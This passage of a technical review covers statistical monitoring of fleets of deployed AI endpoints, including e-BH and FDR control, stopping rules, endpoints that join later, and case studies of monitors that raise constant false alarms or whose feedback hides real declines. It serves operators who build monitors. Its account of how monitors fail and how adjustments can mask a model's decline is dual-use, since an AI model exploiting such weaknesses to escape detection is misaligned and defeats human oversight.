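Xu and colleagues applied the same principle to Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure and tested it on six standard data sets. At an FDR limit of 5%, the closed version made between 0% and 33% more discoveries. Goeman later improved Benjamini-Hochberg under PRDS, with gains of up to 9% on the same data sets at that limit. None of these data sets came from monitoring AI systems.

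Closed e-BH also lets the operator choose the type of guarantee after seeing the e-values. To limit the family-wise error rate instead, the operator flags an endpoint only if every group containing it has an average e-value of at least $1/\alpha$. In the example with ten endpoints, the endpoint with an e-value of 60 passes at the 10% level because the lowest average of any group containing it is 10.5. Bonferroni would have required an e-value of 100. The operator could automatically suspend that endpoint and open tickets for the other four. Both guarantees hold together because they use the same e-values.

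### Canary tests at Netflix

In a 2026 article in the magazine *ERCIM News*, Michael Lindon of Netflix presents e-BH as a good fit for *canary tests*. In such a test, a company gives a new software version to a small random subset of devices and compares them in real time with devices running the old version. If performance gets worse, the company aborts the release.

A canary test may track hundreds of metrics, such as loading time, response delay and interruptions to a video stream. Newer tests may also include a language model's ratings of AI-generated output. These metrics depend on each other in complicated ways. For example, a slow network connection can worsen several at once. Lindon recommends monitoring each metric with an e-process and applying e-BH across the metrics, because Benjamini-Hochberg requires positive dependence.

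Each metric here corresponds to an endpoint in a fleet. If the new version is harmless on every metric, an FDR limit of 5% also limits the chance of a needless abort to 5%. If the version has made some metrics worse, aborting is right even if e-BH flags a few others by mistake. Averaging the e-values would trigger an abort at least as early as e-BH with the same limit.

The list of flagged endpoints is useful afterwards, when an engineer has to find the lines of code that caused the problem. Lindon describes how an AI agent could do this by reading the code changes, proposing a cause, editing the code and running another canary test. If an endpoint is flagged by mistake, the agent could look for a problem that doesn't exist.

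Lindon explains why the method suits the task but reports no false-alarm rates or detection times, and doesn't say whether Netflix uses e-BH in production. The article is therefore evidence that industry is interested in the method, but not that it works well in practice.

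## Stopping a whole fleet at a time chosen from the data

The proof for e-BH assumed that the operator reads every endpoint's wealth at a time fixed in advance. Most operators would rather run e-BH every hour and send out the list after an event such as the first flag, the tenth flag or the end of the grading budget. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) studies this practice, which keeps the FDR within its limit if each healthy endpoint's wealth still has an expected value of at most 1 at the time of the report. A test martingale guarantees this only for stopping rules that use its own stream, but the timing of a fleet report depends on all the streams.

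### When one stream reveals another's next result

Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of e-process. A *local* e-process is an e-value at every stopping time that depends only on its own stream's record. A *global* e-process is an e-value at every stopping time that depends on the records of all the streams. Most e-processes are local because they were designed for a single null hypothesis.

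Their counterexample has two streams of fair coin tosses, A and B. A bettor on stream A always bets on heads, so heads multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. Stream B shows A's tosses one step early. After one toss, someone who watches both streams knows A's next toss and lets A continue only if it will be heads.

| A's first toss | A's next toss, visible in B | Decision | A's wealth at the stop |
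|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | continue | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | stop | 1.50 |
| Tails | Heads | continue | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | stop | 0.50 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expected wealth at the stop is 1.25. An observer who kept going as long as the next toss was heads would raise it to 2.

A fleet can produce the same effect. Suppose endpoints A and B run identical copies of a model and answer the same test questions, but B is an hour ahead. In the running example, an error triples the wealth, so when B makes an error, A's wealth will triple within the hour. If the operator waits for A's next answer when B has made an error and otherwise reports at once, A's expected wealth at the report is $0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.10$.

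When endpoints share a reference set, one endpoint's scores can give information about another's even if no endpoint runs ahead. With the nine reference scores of the earlier example, a bet that pays 10 if A's first score exceeds them all is fair given only A's record. But if B's first healthy score has just exceeded all nine, A's chance of doing so rises from 1/10 to 2/11, and the bet's expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.8. Conformal test martingales, which are already valid only for stopping rules based on their own p-values, therefore need particular care in a fleet.

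### Which alarms stay valid

Ville's inequality still controls false alarms on a single stream. It limits the chance that a healthy endpoint's wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$, so the same limit applies at the stopping time, however that time is chosen. In the coin example, the chance that A's wealth is 20 or more at the stop is at most 5%, whatever the observer knows. Bonferroni over 200 endpoints also remains valid, because each healthy endpoint has at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of its wealth ever reaching 4,000.

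e-BH needs the expected value itself, so it loses its guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that one divided by the stopped wealth is still a valid p-value, so e-BH turns into the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on p-values with unknown dependence. For 200 endpoints, the FDR limit can then grow by the factor of about 5.9 given earlier. That is an upper bound, and the coin example shows only that the proof fails, not that the FDR rises anywhere near that much.

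### Closing the leak or discounting the evidence

Dependence between endpoints is harmless if it stays within a round. Wang and colleagues prove that local e-processes built by multiplying successive bets are also global if, given a round's inputs, such as the prompts sent to all endpoints, the responses are independent of everything in earlier rounds. Identical copies that answer the same question in the same round meet this condition. The operator may use earlier results to choose the next prompts and to decide whether to stop. The bettor may also use one endpoint's history to set the stake on another, for instance by betting more on all of a provider's endpoints once one of them starts to fail.

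Dandapanthula and Ramdas state more directly that the proof needs each betting factor to have an expected value of at most 1, given the past of all streams. For the error-rate bets, a healthy endpoint's chance of an error on its next answer must therefore be at most 5%, even when its neighbours have just failed.

Wang and colleagues warn about asynchronous experiments, in which the numbering of observations does not follow the order of events, as is often the case in fleet logs. A busy endpoint may reach its 700th answer on the day a quiet one reaches its 300th. If both receive the same trick question that day and the operator lines up the streams by answer number, the quiet endpoint's 300th entry reveals information about the busy endpoint's 700th. Sorting by clock time does not fix this if one endpoint's grades arrive before another's. The operator can group all answers to the same question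 into one round and report only on complete rounds, but this delays every report until the slowest log is in. Drawing separate questions for each endpoint avoids the delay. If the streams are fully independent, local e-processes are always global, but a shared judge or reference set can still make the streams dependent.

When nobody can rule out a leak, the operator can discount the evidence with an *adjuster*, an increasing function $A$ with

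$$\int_1^\infty \frac{A(x)}{x^2}\,dx \le 1.$$

The operator applies it to the highest wealth the endpoint has reached so far. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this peak ever reaches $x$ is at most $1/x$. In the worst case the chance equals $1/x$ for every $x$, so the peak has density $1/x^2$. The integral is then the expected value of the adjusted peak. The bound holds for the peak over the stream's whole life, and the peak so far is never higher than that. The adjusted value is therefore an e-value at any moment, even one chosen with knowledge of the future.

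One adjuster is $\sqrt{x} - 1$, which matches the earlier conversion from p-values to e-values. It turns a peak of 400 into an e-value of only 19.

### Why the first alarm on a healthy fleet is always wrong

Even with global e-processes, the operator cannot combine an FDR limit at every stopping time with a finite average run length (ARL). To prove this, Dandapanthula and Ramdas suppose that nothing ever changes and that the operator stops at the first flag, at time $T$. If the fleet's ARL, $E[T]$, is finite, then $T$ is finite with probability 1. Every flag raised at $T$ is false, so the false share is 1, and its expected value, the FDR, is also 1.

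A longer average run length (ARL), such as 10,000 hours, only delays a report that is just as wrong. Waiting for five flags instead of one doesn't help either, because the report then contains at least five false flags.

Limiting the FDR at each fixed time doesn't limit it at the first alarm, because the time of that alarm depends on the data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated Gandy and Lau's method, which applies Benjamini-Hochberg to CUSUM p-values at every step with a 5% limit. On 100 healthy streams, its FDR was 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7% at times 100, 200 and 400. When monitoring instead stopped at the first flag within 400 steps, the FDR was 91%.

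*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* states that a strict FDR limit at all times implies an infinite ARL, and so probably long delays in the worst case. An operator who accepts this can run e-BH on the e-processes that divide a fixed total weight among starting times. The FDR then stays within $\alpha$ at every stopping time, and the chance that a healthy fleet ever produces a flag is at most $\alpha$. However, late changes take longer to detect.

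### Error over patience

For operators who want late changes detected as fast as early ones, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to let the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. They define *error over patience* (EOP) as

$$\mathrm{EOP} = \sup_{\text{change times}}\;\sup_{\tau}\;\frac{\mathrm{FDR}(\tau)}{E[\tau]},$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all stopping times with a finite expected value. If the EOP is at most $a$, a report has an FDR of at most $aB$ under any stopping rule that takes at most $B$ hours on average.

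Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies the e-BH rule to e-detectors. It flags the $r$ endpoints with the highest values, where $r$ is the largest rank at which the $r$-th highest value is at least $K/(ar)$. The proof of e-BH carries over with one change. A healthy endpoint's e-detector has an expected value of at most $E[\tau]$ instead of 1, and it counts only until the endpoint changes. If endpoint $i$ is healthy for its first $\nu_i$ hours, then

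$$\mathrm{FDR}(\tau) \le \frac{a}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} E[\min(\tau, \nu_i)] \le a\,E[\tau].$$

Suppose an operator of 200 endpoints wants an FDR of at most 0.1 and expects to monitor for 720 hours before reporting. The level is $a = 0.1/720 = 1/7{,}200$, so each endpoint on a list of $r$ must have a value of at least $1{,}440{,}000/r$, or 144,000 for a list of ten. If reviewers grade one answer per endpoint per hour, an endpoint whose error rate rises from 5% to 15% takes about 169 hours after the rise to reach 144,000, however long it was healthy before.

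With the same FDR limit of 0.1, e-BH on weighted e-processes would need about 85 hours if the ten endpoints changed at the start, but about 250 if they changed after 500 healthy hours. (These figures use the weights $1/(s(s+1))$, which Dandapanthula and Ramdas give as an example.)

The budget holds if the operator reports at the first flag or after 720 hours, whichever comes first. It doesn't hold without the 720-hour cutoff, because the expected wait for a first flag on a healthy fleet is at least 7,200 hours, and by then the limit on the FDR has grown to 100%. Few operators can calculate how long a rule will run on average, so a fixed latest date is the safest way to stay within the budget.

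The bound becomes tighter when many endpoints have drifted. If half of the fleet was faulty from the start, the limit in the example falls from 10% to 5%. The EOP guarantee also gives a minimum expected wait for alarms that require several flags. If at most two endpoints ever drift and the operator waits for five flags, at least three are false. The false share is then at least 3/5, so the expected wait is at least $0.6 \times 7{,}200 = 4{,}320$ hours.

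Error over patience doesn't fix leaks between streams, because the e-detectors must also be valid for stopping rules that use the whole fleet's record.

### How the procedures did in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the procedures on 100 independent streams of normally distributed data over 400 steps, with an error budget of 5%. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The user stopped at the first flag, and they measured the delay only in runs with no flag before the change.

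| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | Correct flags in the first report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 29 |
| Bonferroni on the same e-detectors | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 | 30 |
| Gandy-Lau, 5% at each step | 91% | 62% | 1.2 | 12 |
| Gandy-Lau, 5% divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 |

The first report contained at best about two of the 50 changed streams, so an operator who stops there learns that something is wrong but little about how far it has spread. When monitoring continued, e-d-BH took 77 steps after the change to list 80% of the changed streams at once, and Bonferroni took 112. Separate monitors with no correction for the number of streams took 68 steps, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without changes.

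Two Bayesian methods assumed that each stream had a 50% chance of ever changing. One flags streams as long as the average probability that a flagged stream is healthy is at most 5%. When the simulated changes followed the assumption, its FDR was 3.8% and it made its first report 26 steps after the earliest change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. But when no stream changed, its FDR was 95%. The other method, MD-FDR, requires much stronger evidence when it flags only a few streams. Its FDR stayed lower when the assumption was wrong, at 2.9% with no changes and 0.9% with 50 changes at step 101. It reported those 50 changes slightly sooner than e-d-BH (after 27 steps instead of 29). For changes at step 251 it was slower (33 steps instead of 29), because it assumes that new changes become less likely over time.

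The monitors in these experiments were given the size of the shift, so e-d-BH and Bonferroni performed better than they would on a real fleet. A harder experiment used heavy-tailed data, streams with a correlation of 0.5, and bets based only on the sign of each observation. The FDR again stayed well below 5%.

Identifying which streams changed takes longer than detecting that some did. When 25 of 50 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, a monitor that summed all the streams' CUSUM statistics raised an alarm after 8 steps on average, while e-d-BH took 27 with about the same ARL. An operator could use the faster alarm to increase grading across the fleet, then wait for e-d-BH to identify which endpoints changed.

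### Flags that disappear

The guarantees for e-BH and e-d-BH cover the endpoints on the list at the time of the report. An endpoint can drop off the list later, even without new evidence about it. Suppose a fleet has two endpoints, each with an e-value of 25, and $\alpha = 0.05$. e-BH flags both, because flagging two endpoints requires each e-value to be at least 20. If the second endpoint's e-value then falls to 15, the first loses its flag too, because flagging only one endpoint requires an e-value of at least 40.

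*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) objects that this makes people regret collecting data. In a variant of the paper's example, the two endpoints have e-values of 30 and 12 on Monday, and 15 and 30 on Tuesday. e-BH flags neither endpoint on either day. If the operator had stopped grading the first endpoint after Monday, both e-values would be 30 on Tuesday and e-BH would flag both endpoints. The operator therefore has to think about which endpoints to keep grading. The paper calls a procedure *carefree* if more data can never remove a flag.

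The obvious way to do this, running e-BH on each endpoint's highest wealth so far, keeps the FDR within its limit if the endpoints are independent. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that the limit can fail under dependence. In their counterexample, two healthy endpoints both start with wealth $1/(2\alpha)$ with probability $2\alpha$, and both start with 0 otherwise. Each step has three equally likely outcomes: both endpoints halve their wealth, the first doubles its wealth while the second halves, or the second doubles while the first halves. These bets are fair, but the FDR is about $1.08\alpha$. In the same example, the guarantee also fails for closed e-BH, and for the fleet-wide alarm based on averages if the operator averages peaks instead of current values.

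The example rules out a general guarantee, though few operators would mind an excess of 8% over the limit, and in a simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses the FDR on peaks stayed below the limit. Tavyrikov and colleagues restore the guarantee with adjusters, but they describe the resulting loss of power as appreciable.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure is an alternative to adjusters. It requires only valid p-values, and one divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value at any time. The table compares the rules at $\alpha = 0.05$ when ten of 200 endpoints have drifted, using the running example's bets and a change at the start.

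| Rule | Wealth each endpoint needs | Answers | Keeps flags and tolerates leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH, current wealth | 400 | 85 | no |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, highest wealth | 2,350 | 111 | yes |
| Bonferroni, highest wealth | 4,000 | 118 | yes |
| e-BH, adjuster $(x - 1 - \ln x)/(\ln x)^2$ | 46,000 | 153 | yes |
| e-BH, adjuster $\sqrt{x} - 1$ | 161,000 | 171 | yes |

An operator who wants permanent flags for a fleet of this size should therefore prefer Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure to either adjuster. Adjusted values are still useful for averaging or weighting the evidence, which requires e-values.

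Keeping every endpoint that e-BH or e-d-BH has ever flagged has no FDR guarantee, and the risk is much greater with e-d-BH. Suppose ten of 200 endpoints have drifted and stay flagged, and the FDR limit is 10%. With e-BH applied to e-processes, an eleventh endpoint needs a wealth of about 182 to be flagged, and each healthy endpoint has at most a 1 in 182 chance of ever reaching it. The expected number of false additions is therefore at most about one, however long monitoring lasts. With e-d-BH and the 720-hour budget, the threshold is about 131,000, but a healthy endpoint's chance of reaching it grows with time. After a year, there could be about 13 false additions on average, more than the ten correct flags.

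### Endpoints that join later

Fleets rarely stay the same. If endpoints arrive one at a time and the operator must decide on each before seeing the next, the problem becomes one of online testing. Xu and Ramdas introduced a rule for this called e-LOND, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, describe and extend. It flags the $t$-th endpoint if its e-value is at least $1/\alpha_t$, where

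$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1).$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the number of earlier flags, and the weights $\gamma_t$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. An operator who expects at most 200 endpoints can give each a weight of 1/200. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and four earlier flags, the next endpoint needs an e-value of 400, the same as e-BH requires for a list of five. However, under e-LOND a later flag never lowers the e-value that an earlier endpoint needs. If the number of endpoints has no limit, the weights must shrink. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ and the same $\alpha$ and four earlier flags, the 50th endpoint would need an e-value of 5,100.

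e-LOND is valid under any dependence. If it flags endpoint $j$, the final list has at least $R_{j-1}+1$ entries, so that endpoint adds at most $1/(R_{j-1}+1)$ to the false share. A flag also requires $\alpha_j E_j \ge 1$. Each healthy endpoint therefore contributes at most $\alpha_j E_j/(R_{j-1}+1) = \alpha\gamma_j E_j$, which has an expected value of at most $\alpha\gamma_j$. These contributions add up to at most $\alpha$.

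Zhang and colleagues consider e-LOND too cautious because its weights don't depend on how much of the error budget earlier tests have used. Their e-LORD method instead uses a chosen fraction of the remaining budget on each test. If 0.04 of a budget of 0.1 has been used, four endpoints have been flagged and the fraction is 1%, the level is $0.01 \times 0.06 \times (4 + 1) = 0.003$, so the next endpoint needs an e-value of about 333 to be flagged. Flags raise later levels but, unlike in the p-value method LORD, don't restore any of the budget. By default, the fraction increases after each endpoint that passes and decreases after each flag.

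The greater flexibility requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 *given the earlier decisions*. E-values from endpoints that share a reference set violate this condition, because a false flag on one endpoint suggests that the set was an unlucky draw, which raises the expected e-value of the next endpoint. e-LOND is safer for such a fleet.

Both methods make one final decision per endpoint, whereas most operators monitor each endpoint continuously. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) covers continuous monitoring in networks where sensors join and leave. At time $t$, the method divides each sensor's Shiryaev-Roberts statistic by $t$, which makes it an e-value, and applies e-BH to the active sensors. In the e-BH rule, $K$ is a fixed cap on how many sensors can be active at once, so an operator with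 120 active endpoints and a cap of 200 must use $K = 200$. The decision to add or remove a sensor may depend on earlier data and flags, but not on future observations.

When a sensor joins late, all the starting times it missed also count towards its evidence from its first observation. This makes faulty new installations fairly easy to detect. In the running example, with a list of ten out of 200 at the 5% level, an endpoint that joins after 500 hours with a 15% error rate needs about 88 answers to be detected. An endpoint that has been active from the start, and whose error rate changes to 15% at the same moment, needs about 178.

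The method of Lee and colleagues limits the FDR at each fixed time, but not at the time of the first flag. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated the method with 100 healthy streams and a 5% FDR limit. The FDR was 0.15% at step 400 but 5.9% for users who stopped at the first flag.

An operator who wants to report at a time chosen from the data can reserve 200 places in e-BH and keep each empty place's e-value at 1 until an endpoint joins. When an endpoint retires, its place keeps its last e-value. This is valid because, as Tavyrikov and colleagues note, e-BH allows each e-process to stop at its own time, provided they are all valid for the fleet's common record.

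## When real streams break the assumptions

A conformal test martingale limits false alarms only if healthy scores are exchangeable. Real streams often have cycles, trends and memory that violate this assumption, and a monitor that acts on its own alarms can disturb the scores further. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how much these violations matter in one deployed system.

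### A monitor that always raised an alarm

The system used three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5), each predicting the next 96 values of a series. An adapter corrected the forecasts with a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 steps, and updated these corrections after every step with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy data.

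A conformal test martingale determined when the adapter should learn faster. Its score was the sum of the adapter's squared errors over the 96 values, each divided by the variance the adapter predicted. The monitor ranked each score among the latest 250 to get a p-value $p$, then averaged 19 bets of the form $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$. When the wealth reached 20, the monitor raised an alarm and reset the wealth to 1.

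Han and Qu replayed five public data sets, two of transformer temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. With three models, three random seeds and three versions of the monitored system, this gave 135 runs on data with no added errors. If the scores had been exchangeable, then by Ville's inequality at most about 7 runs would have had an alarm on average, but all 135 did. The first alarm came after a median of 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

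These 135 runs all replay the same five series, so they are far from independent. Clean data can also contain real changes in weather or traffic, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Even so, an operator learns very little from a monitor that raises an alarm on every stream.

### Finding the cause

Han and Qu first tested whether the sliding window and the resets, which depart from the textbook martingale, were causing the false alarms. They fed independent synthetic scores to the same code, and at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. They then ran the full pipeline, including the adapter, on artificial data with a smooth pattern, independent noise and no drift. All 60 runs raised an alarm, the first within 67 steps of the start of monitoring.

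Replacing the martingale with e-detectors did not help, because e-detectors also need fair bets and these bets were favourable. Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM versions built from the same bets raised alarms in all 135 real-data runs at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At the 10,000 threshold, Shiryaev-Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas fair bets would lead to about five at most.

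A follow-up paper, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that the artificial and real data had different problems. When monitoring began on the drift-free data, the adapter was still learning how noisy the data were. As its estimate improved, the average score rose from about 90 to 96. New scores therefore tended to exceed earlier ones, which the monitor flagged as drift. Extending the warm-up from 500 steps to 2,000 removed the alarms.

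On the real streams, fixing the noise estimate changed nothing. An important cause there was overlapping labels. The label at each step consists of 96 consecutive values, so two neighbouring labels share 95 of them, and one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. If the noise is independent, scores $k$ steps apart share $96-k$ of their 96 terms, so their correlation is

$$\frac{96-k}{96} \quad \text{for } k < 96,$$

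and zero from then on. Han and colleagues tested this with a simulation in which the scorer knew the true noise level and only the overlap varied.

| Input to the monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Independent synthetic scores | at most 1 of 60 |
| Drift-free data, adapter still learning the noise level | 60 of 60 |
| Drift-free data, noise level held fixed | 1 to 3 of 60 |
| Correct scorer, fresh labels at every step | 2 or 3 of 60 |
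| Correct scorer, overlapping labels | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Real streams, forecasting models without the adapter | 39 or 45 of 45, depending on how errors are scaled |

The last three rows use the textbook martingale, with a growing pool and no resets. In the bottom row, the real streams cause alarms even without an adapter. Overlap contributes to these alarms too, but doesn't fully explain them. When Han and colleagues removed the direct overlap by scoring only one of the adapter's 96 forecast values at a time, between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still raised an alarm, depending on which value they used. Forecast errors also persist, so a model that predicts too much electricity use at noon will probably do the same at one o'clock.

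### How the response to alarms did the damage

Each alarm changed the adapter in three ways for the next 50 steps. It raised the adapter's assumed rate of change, quadrupled its uncertainty about its current corrections (the "soft reset"), and set its rate of forgetting old data. All three changes were meant to speed up learning, but the last one slowed it on the weather data because the adapter was already forgetting faster than the new setting allowed.

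The worst failure came at step 18,536 of the weather series. A period of higher errors had been triggering alarms every 5 to 10 steps, so the response never wore off. With TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at that step was about 12 times that of the same adapter without a monitor. With the other two models, errors grew so large that a safeguard ended all six clean runs. The unmonitored adapter never failed this way on clean data.

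Han and Qu traced the failure to the soft reset. The soft reset alone reproduced all six failures, while the instruction to expect faster change caused none in nine runs. In Han and colleagues' 450 runs, most of which contained corrupted labels, removing only the soft reset from the full response reduced such failures from 60 to 1.

The size of this failure depended on an unrealistic setup in which the adapter saw each label immediately, even though the labels contained future values. When labels arrived 96 steps late, no clean weather run failed, but the monitored adapter's final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the unmonitored one. On artificial data with known changes, which the response was meant to handle, the monitored adapter took longer to recover than the unmonitored one in all three seeds, and its error was roughly four times as high.

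A correct alarm can also lead to the wrong response, because the same alarm can have different causes. Han and colleagues tried a better monitor that switched from the adapter to the original forecasting model for 480 steps after an alarm. When the labels were corrupted, this cut the error by about a third compared with leaving the adapter running. When the data had really changed, it made the error two to seven times as large, because the adapter would have learned the new pattern.

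An operator of a language model faces this choice when an alarm could automatically roll back an update or tighten a filter. A monitor like this one would trigger the response constantly, so it is safer to measure how the response affects a healthy system before automating it.

### False alarms and correct alarms about harmless patterns

These results don't contradict Ville's inequality, because the null hypothesis, that the scores are exchangeable, was false on the real streams. Many of the alarms were therefore statistically correct detections of dependence, but an operator who wanted to know whether the system had broken would call them false alarms.

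A more powerful test of exchangeability makes this problem worse. The e-process for yes/no data in *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen, 2021) will eventually reach any threshold if each observation depends on the one before, even if the stream has behaved the same way since the first day. An operator who considers such dependence normal needs a null hypothesis that allows it.

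### Where language-model streams have the same problem

Neither study monitored a language model, so the figure of 135 out of 135 doesn't show how often a monitor would fail on one. But the causes of failure are common in language-model deployments, where Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify.

Suppose a monitor scores every turn of a conversation and bets with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In an extreme case, all five turns of a conversation about an unusual topic get the same p-value. The wealth then grows from 1 to at least 20 if that p-value is 0.075 or less. A single healthy conversation therefore has a 7.5% chance of causing a false alarm, which exceeds a 5% limit for the monitor's lifetime.

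Daily cycles can be just as harmful. Suppose office workers use a system for eight hours a day and their questions always score higher than questions at other times. During those hours the p-values lie between 0 and 1/3, and each score adds an average of 0.36 to the logarithm of the wealth. With ten scores an hour, a CUSUM would typically pass a threshold of a billion every working day.

Overlap arises whenever a monitor computes a moving average, as in Chauvin and colleagues' field study. It also arises when outcomes take time to observe. If the label is whether a customer complains within a week, one service outage affects the labels of a week of answers.

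Feedback can hide real changes as well as create alarms. When Han and colleagues shifted the labels permanently, the adapter absorbed the shift within 96 steps. An e-detector given every 96th score from the adapter detected none of 45 shifts within 960 steps. When given the original forecasting model's errors instead, the same detector found 28 and raised no alarms in the matching period of the clean runs. A language-model system that adjusts its prompts or filters after bad outputs could hide a decline in the underlying model in the same way. Running an unadjusted copy on a sample of traffic would give the monitor a signal that these adjustments can't affect.

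### Testing the conditional mean

The error-rate bets that Timans and colleagues use do not require exchangeability. They require that the conditional expected loss stay within the tolerance while the model is healthy, and that the monitor receive each loss before it places the next bet.

The tolerance therefore has to cover the worst healthy period. Suppose a model errs on 3% of answers at night and 8% during an eight-hour working day, with answers spread evenly over 24 hours. A single tolerance must be at least 8%. If both rates double, only the daytime answers provide evidence against the null hypothesis, and an alarm at the 5% level takes about 260 answers. Separate tolerances of 3% at night and 8% by day reduce this to about 153, but the operator has to know the cycle in advance.

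This approach doesn't solve the overlap problem. Suppose the monitor bets on the error rate over the latest 24 answers, and four of them were wrong. The next window shares 23 of those answers, so its expected error rate is about 16%, even if the model's true rate is 5%. A bet on another high value is therefore favourable. The operator should bet on each new answer instead of on the moving average.

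### Spacing and batching

Another remedy is to use only scores that are far enough apart. Han and colleagues prove that taking every 96th score restores the false-alarm limit in their simulation with the correct scorer, because those labels share no values. For other streams, the operator has to assume that dependence fades over the chosen gap.

With a score every 96 steps, 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs on the real streams still raised an alarm. All 45 had done so with more frequent scoring, and a 5% limit would allow about two. Much of the improvement came from checking less often, since the number of alarms per score fell by only 17% to 42%.

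Spacing also delays detection. In an hourly series, a spacing of 96 steps is four days, so collecting even two extreme scores takes at least that long. In a live test with permanently shifted labels, the detector monitoring the original model's errors raised alarms in 43 of 45 runs. Its median delay was 405 steps, or 501 when labels came late, which is about 17 and 21 days for hourly data. It also raised an alarm in 8 of 45 runs in the matching period without a shift.

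Batching uses the observations that spacing discards. An operator can combine all the dependent observations from a conversation or a day into one score. This works if the batches are exchangeable. Daily batches average out a daily cycle, but if weekends differ from weekdays, the operator needs weekly batches, and the monitor then can't react until the week is over.

### Allowing for context

Comparing each score with healthy scores from a similar context removes predictable differences without waiting for a batch to finish. It assumes the chosen context explains the dependence. Most of the waiting happens before monitoring starts. At one score an hour, collecting just 99 healthy scores for each hour of the week takes almost two years.

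Reweighting the calibration scores, as Prinster and colleagues' WATCH does, requires less data in principle. Han and colleagues replayed WATCH on 180 clean runs, using summaries of the recent data as context. It raised an alarm in every run, and in 141 of them it did so before reweighting could take effect. On three of the five series, the weights later became so uneven that the monitor was effectively using a single calibration score. Other summaries might work better, but reweighting contexts cannot remove the dependence between overlapping labels.

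Xie suggests monitoring for a change in a score's conditional distribution given the past. Normal dependence would then count as healthy, but the operator has to model it, and the drift-free experiment shows that a model that is still learning can itself cause alarms.

Newer methods avoid assuming exchangeability, but their guarantees are approximate. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) develops a normal approximation that holds at all times for dependent series whose distributions change. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2026) presents a change detector for dependent data that reliably controlled false alarms in simulations. The paper applies the detector to exchange rates, electricity markets and air traffic, so its performance on language-model scores is unknown.

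### Replaying clean data through the deployed monitor

Operators can check whether any method works on their own stream by replaying healthy data through it. Han and Qu recommend accompanying every claim of anytime validity with the number of alarms on clean data and a test of the deployed code on data that satisfy the null hypothesis. The replay should last as long as the planned deployment because, as Leong notes, empirical false-alarm rates apply only to the stream lengths tested.

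A replay that only checks the monitor adds no detection delay, but it can require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of healthy months would contain an alarm, an operator needs 59 independent months without an alarm, or almost five years of data from one endpoint. A single alarm in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.7%. Pooling one month of data from each of 59 endpoints would be faster, but it is valid only if the endpoints behave alike and don't share disturbances.

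A single long healthy period is a poor basis for setting an alarm threshold. Han and colleagues used the first 6,000 scores of each run to set a CUSUM threshold that allowed for serial dependence. On hourly data, that would take 250 days. The detector still raised false alarms in 144 of the 180 clean runs, though after a median of 5,076 steps, compared with 167 for a threshold that ignored dependence.

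The replay must include the warm-up, because the drift-free test failed there. If alarms trigger automatic changes, the replay must also apply those changes and recompute the later scores, because you can't tell from a log of old scores how the system would have behaved after an alarm.
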